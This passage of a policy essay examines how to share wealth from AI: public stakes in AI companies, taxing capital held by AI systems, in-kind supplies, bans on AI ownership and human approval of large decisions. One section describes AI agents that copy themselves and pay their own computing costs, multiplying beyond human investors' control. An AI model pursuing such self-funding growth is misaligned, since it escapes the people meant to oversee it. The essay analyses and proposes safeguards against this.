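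According to Fortune (2026), Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. The couple and their child would together get $250 a month, about as much as their child benefit. A fund earning 5% would need about $123 trillion to replace their old spending and do the same for everyone else. That is roughly two thirds of everything American households own.

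Many AI companies also have no profits to distribute. Anthropic reported an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The fund could instead sell some shares every year. Selling 5% a year would halve its stake in about 14 years, although the remaining shares might be worth more by then.

Analysts who spoke to The Center Square warned that the bill would weaken American AI companies and push work abroad. In theory, a one-time levy on existing shares should do little harm, because it doesn't reduce the reward for future investment. Korinek and Lockwood accept this logic but consider such levies impractical, since investors who have lost half their shares once will worry that it will happen again. The American Action Forum adds that the bill would override the company rules that normally let boards or shareholders decide when to issue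 new shares.

Public ownership can also create a conflict of interest, because a government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it regulates the company strictly. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises this concern about a much smaller proposal. Sanders would put an independent commission in charge of the fund, but the president would nominate all seven members. Non-voting shares would reduce the government's temptation to run the companies, but they would also remove the public control that Sanders wants.

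The smaller proposal came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. By Sanders's figures, that would pay each American about $100 a year. President Trump has also shown interest in giving the public stakes in AI companies, and his government already holds shares in Intel and IBM. But Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found in June that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public such stakes.

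OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out a wider programme that, according to The Next Web (2026), includes a public wealth fund that AI companies would help to pay for, taxes on automated labour and a shift from payroll taxes towards taxes on capital gains and corporate income. Anthropic has called for national funds that hold shares in AI companies, according to The Commons' *What Is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Both companies would gain from public goodwill, and a voluntary contribution would cost them far less than losing half of their shares.

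A fund that holds only AI companies would also be a risky source of income. Seven large technology companies already make up about a third of the S&P 500 share index by value, according to Prospect. OpenAI's proposed fund would spread the risk somewhat by including businesses that adopt AI. Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance, because the shares would pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it transforms the economy, when people would most need the money.

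### When the capital is out of reach

All these schemes need capital that a government can tax or own. Imagine a fully automated country of 100 million people, where capital earns $10 trillion a year. A 30% tax on that income would pay each person $30,000. If a fraction ζ of the capital belongs to AI systems or foreigners whom the government can't tax, the payment becomes:

Payment per person = tax rate × (1 − ζ) × income from capital ÷ population

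| Share of capital the government can't tax | Payment if capital earns $10 trillion | Payment if capital earns $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| 50% | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| 90% | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| 99% | $300 | $3,000 |

If untaxable owners come to hold 90% of the capital while the economy grows tenfold, people still get $30,000, which is now a smaller share of a larger economy. That money could buy less than before if the new owners bid up the price of land. If the untaxable share reaches 99%, the economy has to grow a hundredfold for people to get the same amount.

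Foreign ownership is the more immediate problem for countries that have no large AI companies. They can tax foreign-owned machines on their own territory and what their residents buy from abroad, but not the profits of a data centre in another country. Inequality within these countries might even fall, as Growiec and colleagues note, because less capital income would go to rich residents, but each country as a whole would be poorer.

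### Cash or supplies

Governments could also provide necessities directly. Song shows that this is the cheapest way to guarantee a minimum, although recipients are usually better off with cash of the same value.

A government might want everyone to have at least 300 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it could guarantee this for $45 a person by supplying the electricity itself and preventing resale. People who receive $45 in cash instead may spend a tenth of it on electricity and the rest on food. At that rate, each would need $450 before they chose to buy 300 kilowatt-hours. But someone with $45 in cash can still buy the full amount of electricity, or buy medicine if they need it more. Supplying a good directly is therefore a better way to ensure that nobody goes without it, but it gives people less say than cash over what they need.

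The argument for giving people supplies rather than money is stronger if AI companies might bid up prices. If the price of electricity triples, $45 that used to buy 300 kilowatt-hours buys only 100. Someone guaranteed 300 kilowatt-hours still gets them, but the government has to pay $135 per person, so it now bears the risk of price rises. It could reduce that risk by owning power stations.

Handing out goods instead of cash can also lower prices for everyone nearby. Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran studied a Mexican programme that randomly assigned villages to receive boxes of food, cash of similar value or nothing. "The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers" (2019) reports that food prices fell by about 4% in villages that got the boxes and hardly changed in those that got cash. The difference was larger in poorer, more isolated villages, where few shops competed.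 However, prices fell because food came in from outside the villages, and a country that was short of food overall couldn't lower prices just by moving it around.

Land is harder to guarantee because nobody can make more of it. A government can keep some off the market, as Vienna does with the roughly 220,000 flats it owns, but a later government can reverse this. Since 1980, English councils have had to sell nearly two million homes to their tenants at a discount, and many of these now belong to private landlords. Another option in Song's model is to give everyone equal, non-transferable points to spend on land. This protects people with little money, but people who hardly want land can't trade their points for something they value more.

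O'Neill and colleagues would instead limit the competing demand by capping data centres' energy use. They also propose free public services. A cap would protect households even from buyers with unlimited money, but it would slow AI development, and companies would build in countries without one. Supporters can reply that a cap could apply only when power is scarce, or exempt data centres that build their own power stations.

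### Keeping AI systems from supporting themselves

The simplest way to stop capital from moving out of people's reach is to forbid AI systems from owning it. Idaho and Utah already deny AI systems legal personhood, and a 2025 Ohio bill would also stop them from owning property or running companies. An ownership ban would make clear to courts who owns an AI system's earnings. But it would do little to stop a person from holding money on an AI system's behalf, or a fund manager from letting one make all the decisions.

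Millidge goes further and wants to prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and pay their own running costs. He worries about these abilities in combination. If an agent makes $14 from an hour of computing that costs $10, it has $4 left, so two and a half hours of work pay for an hour of another copy. If the agent could rent the computing itself, the number of copies could grow without any human investor. Millidge would still allow agents that automate a business process or organise an event, as long as they followed human instructions and couldn't pursue long-term plans of their own.

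Governments could enforce a ban on AI systems owning property partly by requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are and to shut down agents with no responsible owner. The main objection is that a country with looser rules could attract the most profitable agents. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so an agreement among a handful of countries could cover most of the supply, but agents that need only ordinary computers would be much harder to catch. Salib and Goldstein, as well as Assadi, also oppose ownership bans because they think AI systems with property would have less reason to fight people. The A-corp, a company with AI managers and registered human owners, might be a compromise because the owners could limit how much the managers keep.

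Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting AI ownership, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they stand to gain by getting round it.

### Human approval and warning signs

Kulveit and colleagues would also require human oversight of critical decisions. For example, a law might require a person to approve any investment above $10 million. In an economy growing by 18% a year, the number of such investments could rise about 27-fold in 20 years. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, a reviewer who once had an hour for each decision would have about two minutes. Raising the limit in line with the economy would keep the workload manageable, but more money would be invested without human approval.

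Approval takes time, so firms in countries that require it may lose business to firms elsewhere. A few days' delay matters less for a power station that takes years to build than for a trade that takes a fraction of a second. A sensible rule would therefore concentrate on large, slow and hard-to-reverse allocations of land, energy and computing power.

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure whether people are losing influence. They would track the shares of GDP going to labour and, separately, to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. In politics, they would track how complex laws have become and how well democratic processes still influence what governments do. Statistics on the labour share already exist, but most of the other measures would need new reporting by companies.

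Companies could manipulate some of these figures. If regulators counted decisions made without human approval, a firm could hire people to approve everything. Regulators could measure human review more accurately by adding deliberately bad proposals to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject.

A measurement is more useful if it triggers action at a set level, such as a tax increase or a pause in automating some decisions. Kulveit and colleagues do not settle which levels are dangerous. Setting a cautious limit in advance would help, since a government might then act before it lost the power to do so. But a cautious limit can also give false alarms. If a government had promised to act once workers received less than half of national income, it would have had to act in the third quarter of 2026 by one American measure but not by another. Yet employers were using slightly more labour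 in that quarter than a year earlier.
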